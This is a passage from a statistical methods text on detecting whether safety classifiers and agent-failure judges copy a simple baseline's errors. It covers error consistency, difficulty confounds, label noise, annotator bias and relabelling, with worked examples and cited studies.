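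Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, $c_{\text{exp}}$ the expected agreement, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies. In the example, both predictors are right on 830 items and both are wrong on 60, so the observed agreement is 0.890. The expected agreement is 0.92 × 0.85 + 0.08 × 0.15, or 0.794. This gives

$$\kappa=\frac{0.890-0.794}{1-0.794}=0.47$$

A value of 1 means the predictors are right and wrong on exactly the same items, 0 means they overlap as much as expected by chance, and a negative value means they overlap less than that.

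The two accuracies limit the values $\kappa$ can take. In the example, it could reach at most 0.66, if all 80 of the guard model's errors were in the conflict set. For a guard model with 99% accuracy, $\kappa$ would be only 0.11 even if all ten of its errors were in the conflict set. A low $\kappa$ for a very accurate classifier is therefore not reassuring, and the tester should also report the error rates inside and outside the conflict set.

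In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret $\kappa$ more concretely by supposing that one predictor copies the other's result, right or wrong, with probability $p_{\text{copy}}$ and otherwise answers independently. If the two accuracies are equal, $\kappa$ equals $p_{\text{copy}}$. If they differ, $\kappa$ also depends on the mismatch. Under this assumption, $p_{\text{copy}}$ is the difference between the guard model's two error rates, 40.0% minus 2.4%, or about 38%. The guard model behaves as if it copied the baseline on 38% of the items and answered the rest with 96% accuracy.

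Klein and colleagues also show that $\kappa$ equals the copying probability whenever the reference predictor is right on exactly half of the items. A tester can arrange this by keeping all 150 conflict items and drawing 150 of the other 850 at random. In the example, $\kappa$ on these 300 items would be about 0.38. Balancing the items this way makes it easier to compare guard models with different accuracies.

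"Copying" describes only the pattern of errors, and similar errors do not prove that two predictors work the same way. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two sorting algorithms that always return the same list but follow different steps. They regard consistent errors as necessary but not sufficient for a common strategy.

One of their experiments used pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. People had an average $\kappa$ of 0.33 with each other. ResNet-50, a standard network, had only 0.07 with people, and so did CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system. The two networks had a $\kappa$ of 0.71 with each other, so CORnet-S's errors were much more like ResNet-50's than like people's, even though it had scored well on other measures of similarity to the brain.

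### Small conflict sets

The conflict set is always smaller than the test set, and often much smaller, so chance can have a large effect on the result. In the example, the guard model's error rate on the 150 conflict items is 40%, with a 95% interval of about 33% to 48%. With 100 prompts instead of 1,000 and the same proportions, the conflict set would contain 15 items and 6 errors. The error rate would still be 40%, but the interval would widen to about 20% to 64%.

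A tester can estimate an interval for $\kappa$ by bootstrapping. The tester draws 1,000 items from the test set with replacement, keeping both predictors' results for each item together, calculates $\kappa$, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the values, roughly 0.38 to 0.55 in the example. If many prompts come from the same template, the tester should draw whole templates instead of single items, because near-copies don't provide independent evidence.

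The tester can check whether the overlap could be a coincidence by simulating two predictors with the same accuracies but independent errors. In the example, such predictors would usually share between 6 and 18 errors, so 60 is far outside the range.

Klein and colleagues found that the interval for $\kappa$ is still about 0.2 wide with 400 items. They recommend at least 1,000 items, with accuracies around 75% and no higher than 90%. Many safety classifiers exceed 90% on their benchmarks, which leaves too few errors to analyze. When Klein and colleagues added intervals to an earlier comparison of 52 image networks, they still found that people resemble each other more than networks resemble people. But each network's interval overlapped with that of the next network in the ranking. A tester who ranks guard models by their similarity to a baseline should expect the same overlap.

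These intervals don't account for the choice of baseline. A tester who tries ten baselines and reports only the highest $\kappa$ will tend to exaggerate the overlap. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) avoids a similar bias by choosing the best simple rule on a random half of the data, scoring it on the other half, and averaging the scores over many splits.

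### The difficulty confound

Two predictors can make errors on the same items simply because some items are difficult. Software engineers encountered this problem when they tried to make systems more reliable by running several independently written programs side by side. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) models the errors that such programs make together. The model's key idea, according to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, is that some inputs are more difficult than others.

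The same reasoning applies to a guard model and a baseline. Let $a_i$ be the baseline's probability of error on items like item $i$, and $b_i$ the guard model's. If the two err independently on items of the same kind, the share of all items on which both are wrong is

$$P(\text{both wrong})=\bar a\,\bar b+\operatorname{Cov}(a,b)$$

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, calculated from the two average error rates. The covariance is positive if items that are hard for one predictor tend to be hard for the other.

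Suppose 100 of the 1,000 prompts are hard, and the baseline is wrong on 90 of these and the guard model on 65. If their errors are independent within the hard prompts and within the easy prompts, we expect both to be wrong on 58.5 of the hard ones. On the 900 easy prompts, the baseline makes 60 errors and the guard model 15, which adds one expected shared error. The expected total is 59.5, almost exactly the 60 in the example, although neither predictor uses the other's cue.

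In this scenario, the baseline is wrong on 90% of the hard prompts, which is much worse than guessing. If the baseline were only guessing on hard prompts, at most half of the guard model's 80 errors would fall in the conflict set on average, giving at most 40 shared errors and a $\kappa$ of 0.27. A larger overlap suggests that something about the items is systematically misleading. The cause could be their vocabulary, an unusual topic or a wrong label. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) attributes 19.4% of 3,107 apparent guard-model errors to mislabelled benchmark items.

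In a study of image recognition, *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) show how much an image's difficulty can matter. They trained networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and varied the architecture, the training method and the random starting values. Whatever they changed, $\kappa$ between the networks stayed around 0.7. They then compared 11 very different published networks. Practically all of these classified the same 46.0% of the images correctly and the same 11.5% incorrectly, so most of the differences between networks came from the remaining 42.5%.

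When Meding and colleagues removed the images that were easy or impossible for practically every network, $\kappa$ fell sharply, often to nearly zero. The selection itself caused part of this drop. If only two networks had been used to choose the images, the remaining images would be exactly those on which the two networks disagreed. With 11 or more networks this effect is weaker, but it still lowers $\kappa$. A tester who wants to set aside difficult items should therefore identify them without using the guard model or the baseline.

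### Controls for difficulty

A simple precaution is to analyze safe and unsafe items separately. Suppose half of the 1,000 prompts are unsafe. The baseline misses 120 of these and wrongly flags 30 safe prompts, while the guard model misses 70 and wrongly flags 10. By chance, we would expect 16.8 common errors among the unsafe prompts and 0.6 among the safe ones. The total of 17.4 is higher than the original 12 because both predictors are too lenient, but it is still far below 60. Barrios and Barrios separated the two kinds of case when they compared models with the image-size rule.

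A stronger control adds a second baseline with the same accuracy but different features. In the example, the second baseline could be a neighbour baseline that uses sentence embeddings and is also right on 850 prompts. If the guard model's errors are due to general difficulty, they should be about as common on prompts that only the first baseline gets wrong as on prompts that only the second gets wrong. The table shows one possible result.

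| Prompts | Number | Guard model's errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both baselines wrong | 50 | 24 | 48% |
| Only the lexical baseline wrong | 100 | 36 | 36% |
| Only the neighbour baseline wrong | 100 | 6 | 6% |
| Both baselines right | 750 | 14 | 1.9% |

The two middle rows are the most informative. Each contains the same number of prompts that only one baseline gets wrong, but the guard model makes six times as many errors on the prompts that the lexical baseline gets wrong. The general difficulty of the prompts doesn't easily explain this gap. If the two error rates had been similar, difficulty could plausibly explain the errors, although the two baselines might also have picked up the same cue. The baselines need similar accuracies because $\kappa$ depends on them, and because a poor baseline produces a large conflict set for reasons that have little to do with any cue.

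Matching on annotator agreement deals with difficulty more directly, but it requires each annotator's votes, which a dataset may not include. Suppose three people labelled every prompt in the example.

| Annotators' votes | Errors in the conflict set | Errors outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 30 of 90 (33%) | 8 of 760 (1.1%) |
| Split | 30 of 60 (50%) | 12 of 90 (13%) |

Split votes are much more common in the conflict set, so its prompts are harder on average. But if the guard model had made errors there at the same rates as on other prompts with the same kind of vote, it would have made about 9 errors instead of 60. So difficulty, as measured by the votes, explains only a small part of the overlap.

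Prompts that are easy for people can be hard for a model. Meding and colleagues showed people pairs of images and asked which one was easier for a network. The participants were right 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so people's sense of difficulty is a useful but imperfect guide to what is hard for a model.

A tester could instead define hard prompts as those that other guard models get wrong. But these models may have learned the same shortcut, in which case matching on their errors would hide the effect. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

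Regression uses all the items instead of only the errors. The tester fits the guard model's score $s_i$ to the recorded label $y_i$ and the baseline's score $b_i$:

$$s_i=\beta_0+\beta_1y_i+\beta_2b_i+\varepsilon_i$$

If $\beta_2$ is positive, the guard model tends to give higher scores to prompts that the baseline scores higher, even among prompts with the same label. Suppose $\beta_0$ is 0.05 and $\beta_2$ is 0.15. For two safe prompts with baseline scores of 0.1 and 0.9, the regression predicts guard-model scores of 0.065 and 0.185. With a threshold of 0.5, the guard model would flag neither prompt, so the association would not affect its accuracy. The regression still detects the association, which is useful when a classifier makes very few errors.

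$\beta_2$ can also be positive without a shortcut, because two prompts with the same label can differ in severity. A request for bomb instructions is more dangerous than a request for shoplifting advice, and a good guard model and a lexical baseline may both give the bomb request a higher score. The tester can add severity ratings, annotator agreement or the other baseline's score to the regression and check whether $\beta_2$ remains positive.

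Spisak (2022), *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, provides the partial confounder test, a formal test that doesn't assume linear relationships or normally distributed scores. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?* applied it to brain-scan data, along with the related full confounder test. The partial test assumes that, given the correct answer, the model's predictions do not depend on the confounder, which in our case would be the baseline's score. The full test assumes that the confounder entirely accounts for the predictions. A guard model's predictions could violate both assumptions, which would suggest that they partly follow the baseline's words but also reflect something else.

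Naagarajan and Streif use a simpler regression for detectors that flag failed runs by AI agents. They predict each detector's score from the length of the run, subtract the prediction, and recalculate the AUROC with what remains. For a detector that uses the agent's activations, the AUROC is still 0.679, down from 0.787, so the detector must use more than length. But their regression leaves out the label, so where failed runs really are longer, subtracting the effect of length also removes some legitimate evidence of failure. Including the label, as in the formula above, reduces this problem.

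### Gains, losses and residual accuracy

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) makes detailed comparisons of this kind for judges of agent failures rather than safety classifiers. These judges are language models that read the record of an agent's failed run and name the step, or the agent within a group, that caused the failure. A good judge should check a suspicious step against the rest of the run.

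GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, was right on 82 of the 163 failures in the AFTraj benchmark, or 50.3%. The baseline, a logistic regression on TF-IDF features, was right on the same number. GPT-4.1 read everything up to the current turn, while the baseline read only the words of that turn.

The baseline and GPT-4.1 have equal scores, but they were right on quite different failures. Both were right on 36, fewer than the 41 expected by chance (82 × 82/163). Each was right on 46 that the other missed, and both were wrong on the remaining 35. The error consistency is −0.13. The shortfall of 5 could easily be a coincidence with so few cases, but there is no sign that GPT-4.1 makes the same errors as the baseline.

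Xu and Gao describe such comparisons with three quantities. Gains ($G$) are the share of all cases that the judge gets right and the baseline gets wrong. Losses ($L$) are the share that the baseline gets right and the judge gets wrong. The cases on which both are right or both are wrong cancel out, so the difference in accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy of the judge}-\text{accuracy of the baseline}=G-L$$

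Residual accuracy is the judge's accuracy on the conflict set, the cases the baseline gets wrong. In the guard-model example, gains are 9% and losses 2%, which accounts for the 7-point difference between the judge's 92% accuracy and the baseline's 85%. The judge gets 90 of the 150 conflict cases right, so its residual accuracy is 60%.

The table gives the results for GPT-4.1 on four sets of failures. Gains and losses are numbers of cases. DVD and EVA are agents that answer questions about videos, and their baseline always predicts the last step. On Aegis, the task is to identify all the faulty agents in a conversation, and the baseline labels every agent as faulty. The values of $\kappa$ follow from Xu and Gao's counts.

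| Data | Cases | GPT-4.1 right | Baseline right | Gains | Losses | Residual accuracy | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFTraj | 163 | 82 | 82 | 46 | 46 | 56.8% | −0.13 |
| DVD | 168 | 111 | 123 | 27 | 39 | 60.0% | 0.08 |
| EVA | 748 | 401 | 400 | 2 | 1 | 0.6% | 0.99 |
| Aegis | 600 | 124 | 9 | 124 | 9 | 21.0% | −0.03 |

GPT-4.1 and the baseline have almost the same accuracy on both AFTraj and EVA, but for different reasons. On EVA, GPT-4.1 named the last step in 744 of the 748 cases, which is almost exactly what the baseline does. It may have chosen that step because of its position or because it looked the most suspicious. Either way, its 53.6% accuracy is no evidence that it can locate errors.

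DVD shows why residual accuracy should be reported with the number of cases that the baseline gets right and the model gets wrong. GPT-4.1 found 60% of the errors that the last-step rule missed, but it also missed 39 errors that the rule found, so it did worse overall.

On Aegis, the baseline identifies exactly the right agents in only 9 conversations, so the conflict set is nearly the whole test set and residual accuracy adds little to ordinary accuracy. The choice of metric matters more. The baseline scores 49.2% and GPT-4.1 50.0% on micro-F1, which gives partial credit for identifying some of the right agents.

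The tie on AFTraj also depends on the mixture of cases. Researchers injected an error into the run in 108 of the failures, and the other 55 occurred naturally. The baseline was right on 65.7% of the injected failures and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 was right on 48.1% and 54.5%. With a larger share of natural failures, GPT-4.1 would have scored higher. The baseline may do better on injected failures because the injected errors leave recognizable wording, but the type of task could matter too, since every coding failure in the test was injected.

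### When the conflict set is almost empty

A very strong cue leaves almost no conflict set to analyze. Xu and Gao found such a cue in ALFAgent, which contains 311 runs of an agent doing household tasks in a text game. Each run has 30 steps and one injected error, such as picking up a CD when the task requires a cellphone. The way the benchmark's developers injected the errors makes the agent's written reasoning stop at the faulty step in 310 of the 311 runs. A rule that picks the last step with written reasoning is therefore 99.7% accurate, and its conflict set contains only one run.

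Xu and Gao fine-tuned two open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-8B, twice each on these labels and tested them on runs from other tasks. All four resulting judges scored between 99.7% and 100%. GPT-4.1, which had no such training, scored 58.8%. Neither accuracy nor residual accuracy could show whether the fine-tuned judges had learned to find errors or only to find where the reasoning stops.

To separate the two, Xu and Gao moved the cue by having another language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, write plausible reasoning for the steps after the error. The reasoning then continued to step 30, while the error stayed where it was. This made the rule wrong on almost every run and created the conflict set that the original data lacked.

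| Judge | Original accuracy | Change after moving the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, two runs | 100.0% and 99.7% | −97.7 and −99.0 points |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, two runs | 99.7% and 99.7% | −35.7 and −30.9 points |
| Qwen3-8B before fine-tuning | 51.4% | −4.5 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | −4.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | −9.0 points |

The fine-tuned judges lost 31 to 99 points, and the judges without this training lost at most 9. The added text could have confused the judges even if they ignored where the reasoning stopped. To estimate this effect, Xu and Gao ran a classifier that scores each step separately, so it can't see where the reasoning stops. This classifier lost 9.0 points, so the extra text alone is unlikely to explain the larger losses.

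Surprisingly, the fine-tuned judges rarely moved their answers to step 30, the new end of the reasoning. In each run, at most 8.4% of the answers that had been at the old end moved there. Most of the others that changed moved to other steps after the error. A tester who counted only the answers that followed the cue to its new position would have missed most of the judges' dependence on the cue, which is clear from their loss of accuracy.

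A further control supports this interpretation. Xu and Gao tested one fine-tuned version of each model with a generic sentence inserted into every step before the error, which left the end of the reasoning in place. Accuracy didn't fall. When they inserted the same sentence after the error instead, the smaller model's accuracy fell by 59.2 points, but the larger model's fell by only 1.3.

All the errors in this experiment came from one injection procedure, and Xu and Gao fine-tuned models of only two sizes. Guard models might respond differently to similar flaws in their training data. Still, the experiment shows that fine-tuning on flawed labels can make a judge rely on a cue it hardly used beforehand, while its accuracy on the original test rises to nearly 100%.

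## What the human labels can and cannot decide

Counting a classifier's errors in the conflict set assumes that the recorded label is right whenever the baseline differs from it. If the label is wrong, the baseline is right, and so is a classifier that agrees with the baseline. Random label errors can therefore make a sound classifier look as if it relies on a shortcut. But when annotators follow the same cue as the baseline, a real shortcut goes unnoticed. Some items may also have no single right label.

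### Random label errors

Suppose a baseline classifies 88% of 10,000 prompts correctly and a guard model 97%. Their errors are independent, so the guard model doesn't use the baseline's cue. The annotators misclick on a random 5% of the prompts and record the opposite label. The conflict set then contains two very different groups of prompts.

| Why the baseline and the label differ | Prompts | Guard model agrees with the baseline |
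|---|---|---|
| The baseline is wrong | 1,140 | 34 (3%) |
| The label is wrong | 440 | 427 (97%) |
| Whole conflict set | 1,580 | 461 (29%) |

With correct labels, the conflict set would contain 1,200 prompts, and the guard model would agree with the baseline on 36 of them, or 3%. The misclicks raise this share to 29% although the guard model hasn't changed. If the baseline is right with probability $b$, the guard model with probability $c$, and the label is wrong with probability $e$, the share is

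$$\frac{e\,b\,c+(1-e)(1-b)(1-c)}{e\,b+(1-e)(1-b)}$$

Even a perfect guard model would agree with the baseline on 28% of this conflict set. This percentage would be higher with a more accurate baseline, because a larger share of the baseline's apparent errors would be label errors. If the baseline were 95% accurate, half of the conflict set would be label errors, and a perfect guard model would agree with the baseline on that half.

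Error consistency between the guard model and the baseline also rises, from 0 to 0.32. Their outputs still match on 85.7% of the prompts, but both now appear less accurate than they are, so the match rate expected by chance is only 78.9%. Simulating two independent predictors with the measured accuracies wouldn't reveal the mistake, because those accuracies are themselves misleading. Comparing the guard model with two equally accurate baselines is safer. A misclick makes any correct baseline look wrong, so random label errors can't explain why a guard model shares many more errors with one baseline than with the other.

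### New labels for WildGuardMix

Few safety datasets come with a measured rate of label error. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) collected new labels for difficult prompts from WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train the guard model WildGuard. Six students who had taken courses in language processing labeled the prompts without seeing the original labels or each other's answers.

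After a shared trial on 30 prompts, the students wrote one sentence about what each user wanted and rated the prompt on a four-point scale from "completely safe" to "completely harmful". Ferrao and colleagues later reduced the scale to safe or harmful. They removed 222 of the 1,946 annotations, mostly because a student had marked the prompt as nonsensical, repeated or too ambiguous. The remaining annotations covered 1,275 prompts.

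The students gave 27.5% of these prompts a different binary label from the one in the dataset. The label changed from safe to harmful for 15.2% of the prompts and from harmful to safe for 12.3%.

This figure covers only difficult prompts, so it is not the error rate of WildGuardMix as a whole. To find them, Ferrao and colleagues trained three classifiers on a tenth of the English training data, ran them on the rest, and kept only the prompts with an average predicted probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. The original dataset marks 70.1% of the selected prompts as adversarial, meaning that their wording disguises the request or tries to get around a model's safeguards.

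Not every changed label is a correction, since the students also disagreed with each other. On the 225 prompts that more than one student labelled, their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.55. If about half of the labels were "harmful", two students would have disagreed on roughly 22% of these prompts, which is not much less than 27.5%. The new labels still seem somewhat better than the old ones, because using them in an otherwise identical training procedure raised a classifier's F1 on other data from 0.800 to 0.811.

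A conflict set may also contain many borderline prompts because of how it is selected. Its labels could then be much less reliable than those of the dataset as a whole, so using the dataset's average error rate in the formula could understate the conflict set's error rate.

Human relabelling changed 18.7% of adversarial prompts from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% of the others. Ferrao and colleagues suggest that disguising a prompt hides its harmful intent from automated labellers more than from people. If so, some of the original labels reflected the prompt's form rather than its intent, and a classifier trained on them could learn to rely on form too.

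### Annotators who follow the baseline's cue

Suppose hurried annotators mark the 4 harmless "kill" questions in the invented set of 200 prompts as unsafe. The rule that flags every "kill" then agrees with the labels on all 44 prompts containing the word, so the 4 questions leave the conflict set. On those questions, the labels would favour a guard model that relies on the word over one that correctly classifies them as harmless, because the second model would appear to make 4 errors and the first none.

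There is some evidence that annotators do this. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a survey of research on toxic comments, describes raters who look for swear words to save time and overlook abuse that contains none. It also reports that some raters consider certain words toxic in any context. The same label can therefore come from a rater who is saving time or from one who believes the word is toxic.

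*Hidden behind the obvious* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2022) compared three datasets of social media posts using lists of 1,532 slurs and 298 swear words. The table shows the share of the posts that annotators considered offensive or abusive, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Dataset | Instructions to annotators | Posts with a listed word | Posts without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | brief definitions, with the final categories settled along the way | 82.7% | 8.4% |
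| Davidson | detailed definitions, and a request not to judge by words alone | 83.7% | 22.3% |
| AbuseEval | a broad definition of "offensive", then experts using a decision tree for "abuse" | 71.6% | 26.3% |

Yin and Zubiaga conclude that crowd workers tend to rely on keywords, that experts do so less, and that good instructions help. They consider the labels in Davidson the least dependent on keywords because that dataset had the lowest chi-squared value. But Davidson was built by searching for posts containing slurs, and only 220 of its 24,783 posts contain no listed word. With so few posts to compare, the chi-squared value would be low almost regardless of how the annotators worked. In percentages, the gap between posts with and without a listed word is wider for Davidson than for AbuseEval.

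The three datasets also contain different posts, and swearing can be a legitimate reason to call a post offensive. The table shows that the words predict the labels, but not that annotators ignored the rest of a post once they saw one of those words.

A better test keeps the text the same and changes what the annotators know about it. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) ran one in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, after finding that features of African American English correlated with toxicity labels in several widely used datasets. Models trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect offensive. In the test, annotators who were told a tweet's dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive. The words were the same, so the difference must have come from how the annotators interpreted them.

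The lower rate isn't necessarily correct, because a note about dialect could also make annotators too lenient. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) calls information about the speaker a "double-edged sword". Such information can explain why a seemingly offensive word is harmless, but it can also trigger an annotator's prejudice.

Annotators' own views also affect the labels. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) had 173 people rate about 600 posts in a typical labelling task, and a separate group rate a smaller selection. More conservative annotators tended to rate posts in African American English as more toxic. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic. The choice of annotators can therefore introduce a dialect cue into a dataset, even if each annotator works carefully.

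A lexical baseline trained on such labels will treat the dialect as a sign of toxicity, and so may the classifier. If the test labels come from similar annotators, the baseline, the classifier and the test labels all agree, and the tester sees nothing unusual.

Test cases with labels fixed in advance can reveal errors that ordinary annotation hides. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites HateCheck, a set of cases that contrast hateful and harmless uses of the same words. Its developers tested four models in 2021, and all four labelled most of the harmless uses of reclaimed slurs as hateful, with accuracies between about 18% and 40%. The same models classified harmless swearing almost perfectly, so they weren't simply flagging every rude word.

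### Labels written by language models

Labels from language models can also follow surface cues. Often several models vote on each label. For *LionGuard*, Foo and Khoo (2024) used three language models to label 138,000 texts in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, and trained their safety classifier only on the 72.2% on which all three agreed. They also tried a fourth model, Llama 2, but it called nearly every text unsafe. They could see this was wrong because they had labelled 200 difficult texts themselves.

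Requiring a unanimous vote removes mistakes that only one model makes, but not those that all three make, for instance because they react to the same slang. *Great Models Think Alike* found a trend towards shared mistakes, so unanimity may become a weaker safeguard.

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes a larger collection with the same weakness. Three models from different companies relabelled conversations from nine safety datasets. The researchers accepted 20,133 unanimous labels directly and had people decide only the disputed cases. This uses limited human time sensibly, but when all three models make the same mistake, no person checks the label.

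*Protect* (2025), which describes a guardrail for companies, audited public safety datasets and found that many labels came from keyword tagging. A lexical baseline would do well on such data simply by reproducing the tagging. An independent audit would be stronger evidence, because the developers had set out to improve this data. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro propose new labels and then checked samples of the changes, so a faulty keyword label that Gemini agreed with could go unnoticed.

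Different language models also give different labels. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had five models label chatbot responses about drugs and weapons from the BeaverTails dataset. Any two models disagreed on roughly 10% to 20% of the responses. A conflict set based on one model's labels could therefore be quite different from a set based on another's.

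### Disagreement about policy and values

Even careful annotators who ignore surface cues may disagree. Suppose 60% of qualified annotators would call a response unsafe and 40% would call it safe. A panel of three that decides by majority would then label it unsafe 65% of the time. Two separate panels would give it different labels 46% of the time, even if no one made a mistake.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish disagreement that shrinks when raters get more context, time or expertise from disagreement that remains. Sabadin and colleagues give an example where context can matter a great deal. The message "don't tell your mum about our chats" could come from an unknown adult or from an older sibling planning a surprise present. Nobody can label it from its words alone, so a disagreement about it is weak evidence about the annotators' values.

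Oesterling and colleagues try to find out what each annotator's decisions depend on by fitting a small, readable model, which they call an annotator policy model, to that person's labels. They do this instead of asking for explanations because asking takes time and people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision.

They first use GPT-4o to extract a list of concepts that matter for safety from the data. For BeaverTails, the list has 483 entries, such as "ammunition". A program marks which concepts are present in each text, without judging whether the text is harmful. They then look for simple rules that reproduce one annotator's labels from these marks. A made-up example is "unsafe if the text mentions a weapon and gives instructions, or if it contains a slur". Every text counts as safe unless a rule applies. In a second version, each concept has a weight of zero or more,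 and a text counts as unsafe when the weights of the concepts present in it add up to a set threshold or more.

To check the method, Oesterling and colleagues told GPT-4o to label data once as if weapons were safe and once as if drugs were safe. The fitted models recovered the difference, relying on drug-related concepts in the first case and weapon-related ones in the second. Across the five language models and two datasets, the fitted models predicted 71% to 83% of the labels correctly, so they describe much, but not all, of what an annotator does.

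The fitted models did even better on the original labels of the BeaverTails responses about drugs and weapons, with an accuracy of 90% to 91%. Oesterling and colleagues suggest that these labels may be more consistent than those from individual language models. But the fitted models use only what a text mentions, much like a lexical baseline, so their success could also mean that mentioning certain things is nearly enough to predict the label.

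Oesterling and colleagues then studied human annotators using DICES, a dataset in which 123 annotators each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations. The annotators judged the chatbot's response, not the user's message. The researchers compared each annotator's rules with rules fitted to safety experts' labels, and also compared demographic groups. They divided disagreement into three kinds that should be handled differently.

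| Kind of disagreement | Example from DICES | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Operational failure: the annotator misunderstands or misapplies the task | Some annotators marked a harmless response unsafe because the user's message was harmful | Better training and quality control |
| Policy ambiguity: the instructions leave the case open | Some annotators wanted the chatbot to refuse or correct the user, and thought changing the subject was not enough | A clearer policy |
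| Value pluralism: people have different views of harm | When a user claimed the Earth was flat and the chatbot kindly changed the subject, Millennials were more likely than older annotators to call this unsafe | A decision about how to take different views into account |

Annotator mistakes, ambiguous policies and differing values affect the conflict set in different ways. If annotators mistakenly rate the user's message instead of the response, a lexical baseline that reads the whole conversation can pick up the same words, and a guard model that correctly judges the response will seem to make errors. If the policy is ambiguous, a guard model may follow its developer's interpretation while the annotators follow another, and the model may then agree with the baseline by coincidence. If people's values differ, a majority label shows only whether the classifier agrees with the larger group.

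The division is less clear than it looks in the table. In DICES, changing the subject serves as an example of both ambiguity and pluralism. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is blurry, since clarifying a policy often means choosing between values. Their models show what annotators disagree about, but not why. An annotator who flags every conversation with a harmful user may have misread the instructions, or may think that a friendly reply to such a user is itself harmful. With only 350 conversations, some rules could also fit an annotator's labels by chance.

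### Relabelling the conflict set

The most direct remedy is to have new annotators relabel the conflict set, and they don't need to be perfect. In the example with 10,000 prompts, suppose they also make random errors on 5%, independently of the first annotators. If the tester keeps only the prompts where the new label also contradicts the baseline, 1,105 of the 1,580 remain. The guard model agrees with the baseline on about 54 of these, so the agreement rate falls from 29% to 5%, close to the true 3%.

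Relabelling only the conflict set, however, biases the result in the baseline's favour. Each correction turns an apparent baseline error into a success, while prompts that the baseline and the label both get wrong keep their labels and still count as successes. If the label errors are random, the effect is small. Even perfect relabelling of the 1,580 prompts would put the baseline's accuracy at 88.6% instead of the true 88.0%.

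The bias is more serious when the original annotators rely on the same cue as the baseline. Suppose the baseline is wrong on 1,200 of the 10,000 prompts, the original annotators make the same mistake on 300 of these, and all other labels are correct. The conflict set then contains 900 prompts, and the new annotators find no label errors in it. The tester would conclude that the labels are excellent and that the baseline is 91% accurate, when its true accuracy is 88%.

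To avoid this, the tester should also relabel a random sample of the remaining 9,100 prompts. A sample of 500 would contain about 16 of the 300 wrong labels. Each sampled prompt represents 18.2 of the remaining prompts, so the tester would estimate about 290 wrong labels, with a 95% interval of roughly 180 to 470. This is imprecise, but enough to show that the problem exists. The tester can then check whether the mislabeled prompts share a word or form.

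The relabelling should also be blind. The new annotators shouldn't see the old label, the outputs of the baseline and the classifier, or whether a prompt comes from the conflict set. Otherwise they may defer to an existing answer or start to expect a mistake in every prompt. Mixing prompts from inside and outside the conflict set in random order prevents annotators from guessing which group a prompt came from. Ferrao and colleagues hid the old labels, which makes their comparison more convincing than a review of proposed changes.

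New labels don't help if the new annotators follow the same cue as the old ones. Annotators are less likely to do this if they have relevant expertise, know the dialect and have enough time. Written instructions can also warn them about words and forms that the baseline relies on, but the warning may lead them to give those words and forms too little weight. If the budget allows, a tester could give the warning to only half of the annotators and compare the two groups' labels.

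### Keeping individual ratings

For prompts on which careful people disagree, the tester can keep every annotator's rating instead of reducing them to one label. A guard model that contradicts a 2-to-1 vote is less clearly wrong than one that contradicts a 10-to-0 vote. Reporting results separately for clear and divided votes avoids counting disagreement with a divided vote as a plain error. The tester can also use individual ratings to check whether the classifier consistently agrees with one group of annotators.

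More ratings don't necessarily make annotators agree more. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) re-annotated three datasets of toxic text, allowing several labels per text, and found that a text's labels can change with its context and that allowing several labels may not improve agreement. Ratings are also expensive. DICES has 43,050 of them for 350 conversations, whereas many datasets have three or fewer per item. Three ratings are weak evidence of general agreement, even when they are unanimous. If 80% of annotators would call a prompt unsafe, three chosen at random will all do so about half the time.

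Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of under-represented groups to those of the majority, so that a model flags whatever any group considers harmful. The added rules can only make a text count as unsafe, so the policy always becomes stricter. This could protect people whose concerns the majority overlooks, but the model would also flag a harmless dialect if any group regarded it as toxic.

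### Comparing the classifier with a person

The tester can also treat one annotator as another predictor by leaving that person's ratings out of the recorded labels and counting how often the person agrees with the baseline in the conflict set. In the example with 5% label errors, a second annotator who is equally careful and makes independent errors would agree with the baseline on 475 of the 1,580 prompts, or 30%, so the guard model's 29% would no longer look suspicious. If the guard model had agreed with the baseline on 60%, label errors of this kind couldn't explain the difference.

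Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for the company Tuteliq, similarly use people as a standard. They tested five systems in eleven languages on pairs of harmful and harmless cases with similar wording. A system meets their standard if its AUROC is not reliably lower than the balanced accuracy of an individual native speaker on the same cases. The two measures are comparable because they are identical for someone who answers only yes or no. The standard is lower for ambiguous cases, since these lower the person's score too. Systems failed to meet it in 51 of the 55 system-language combinations.

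One person may be unusually careful or careless, so the tester should repeat the comparison with several annotators and average the results. The comparison also works only if the cue affects the annotators less than it affects the guard model. If both react to the same dialect, they will agree with the baseline about equally often, and the guard model will appear to have no problem.

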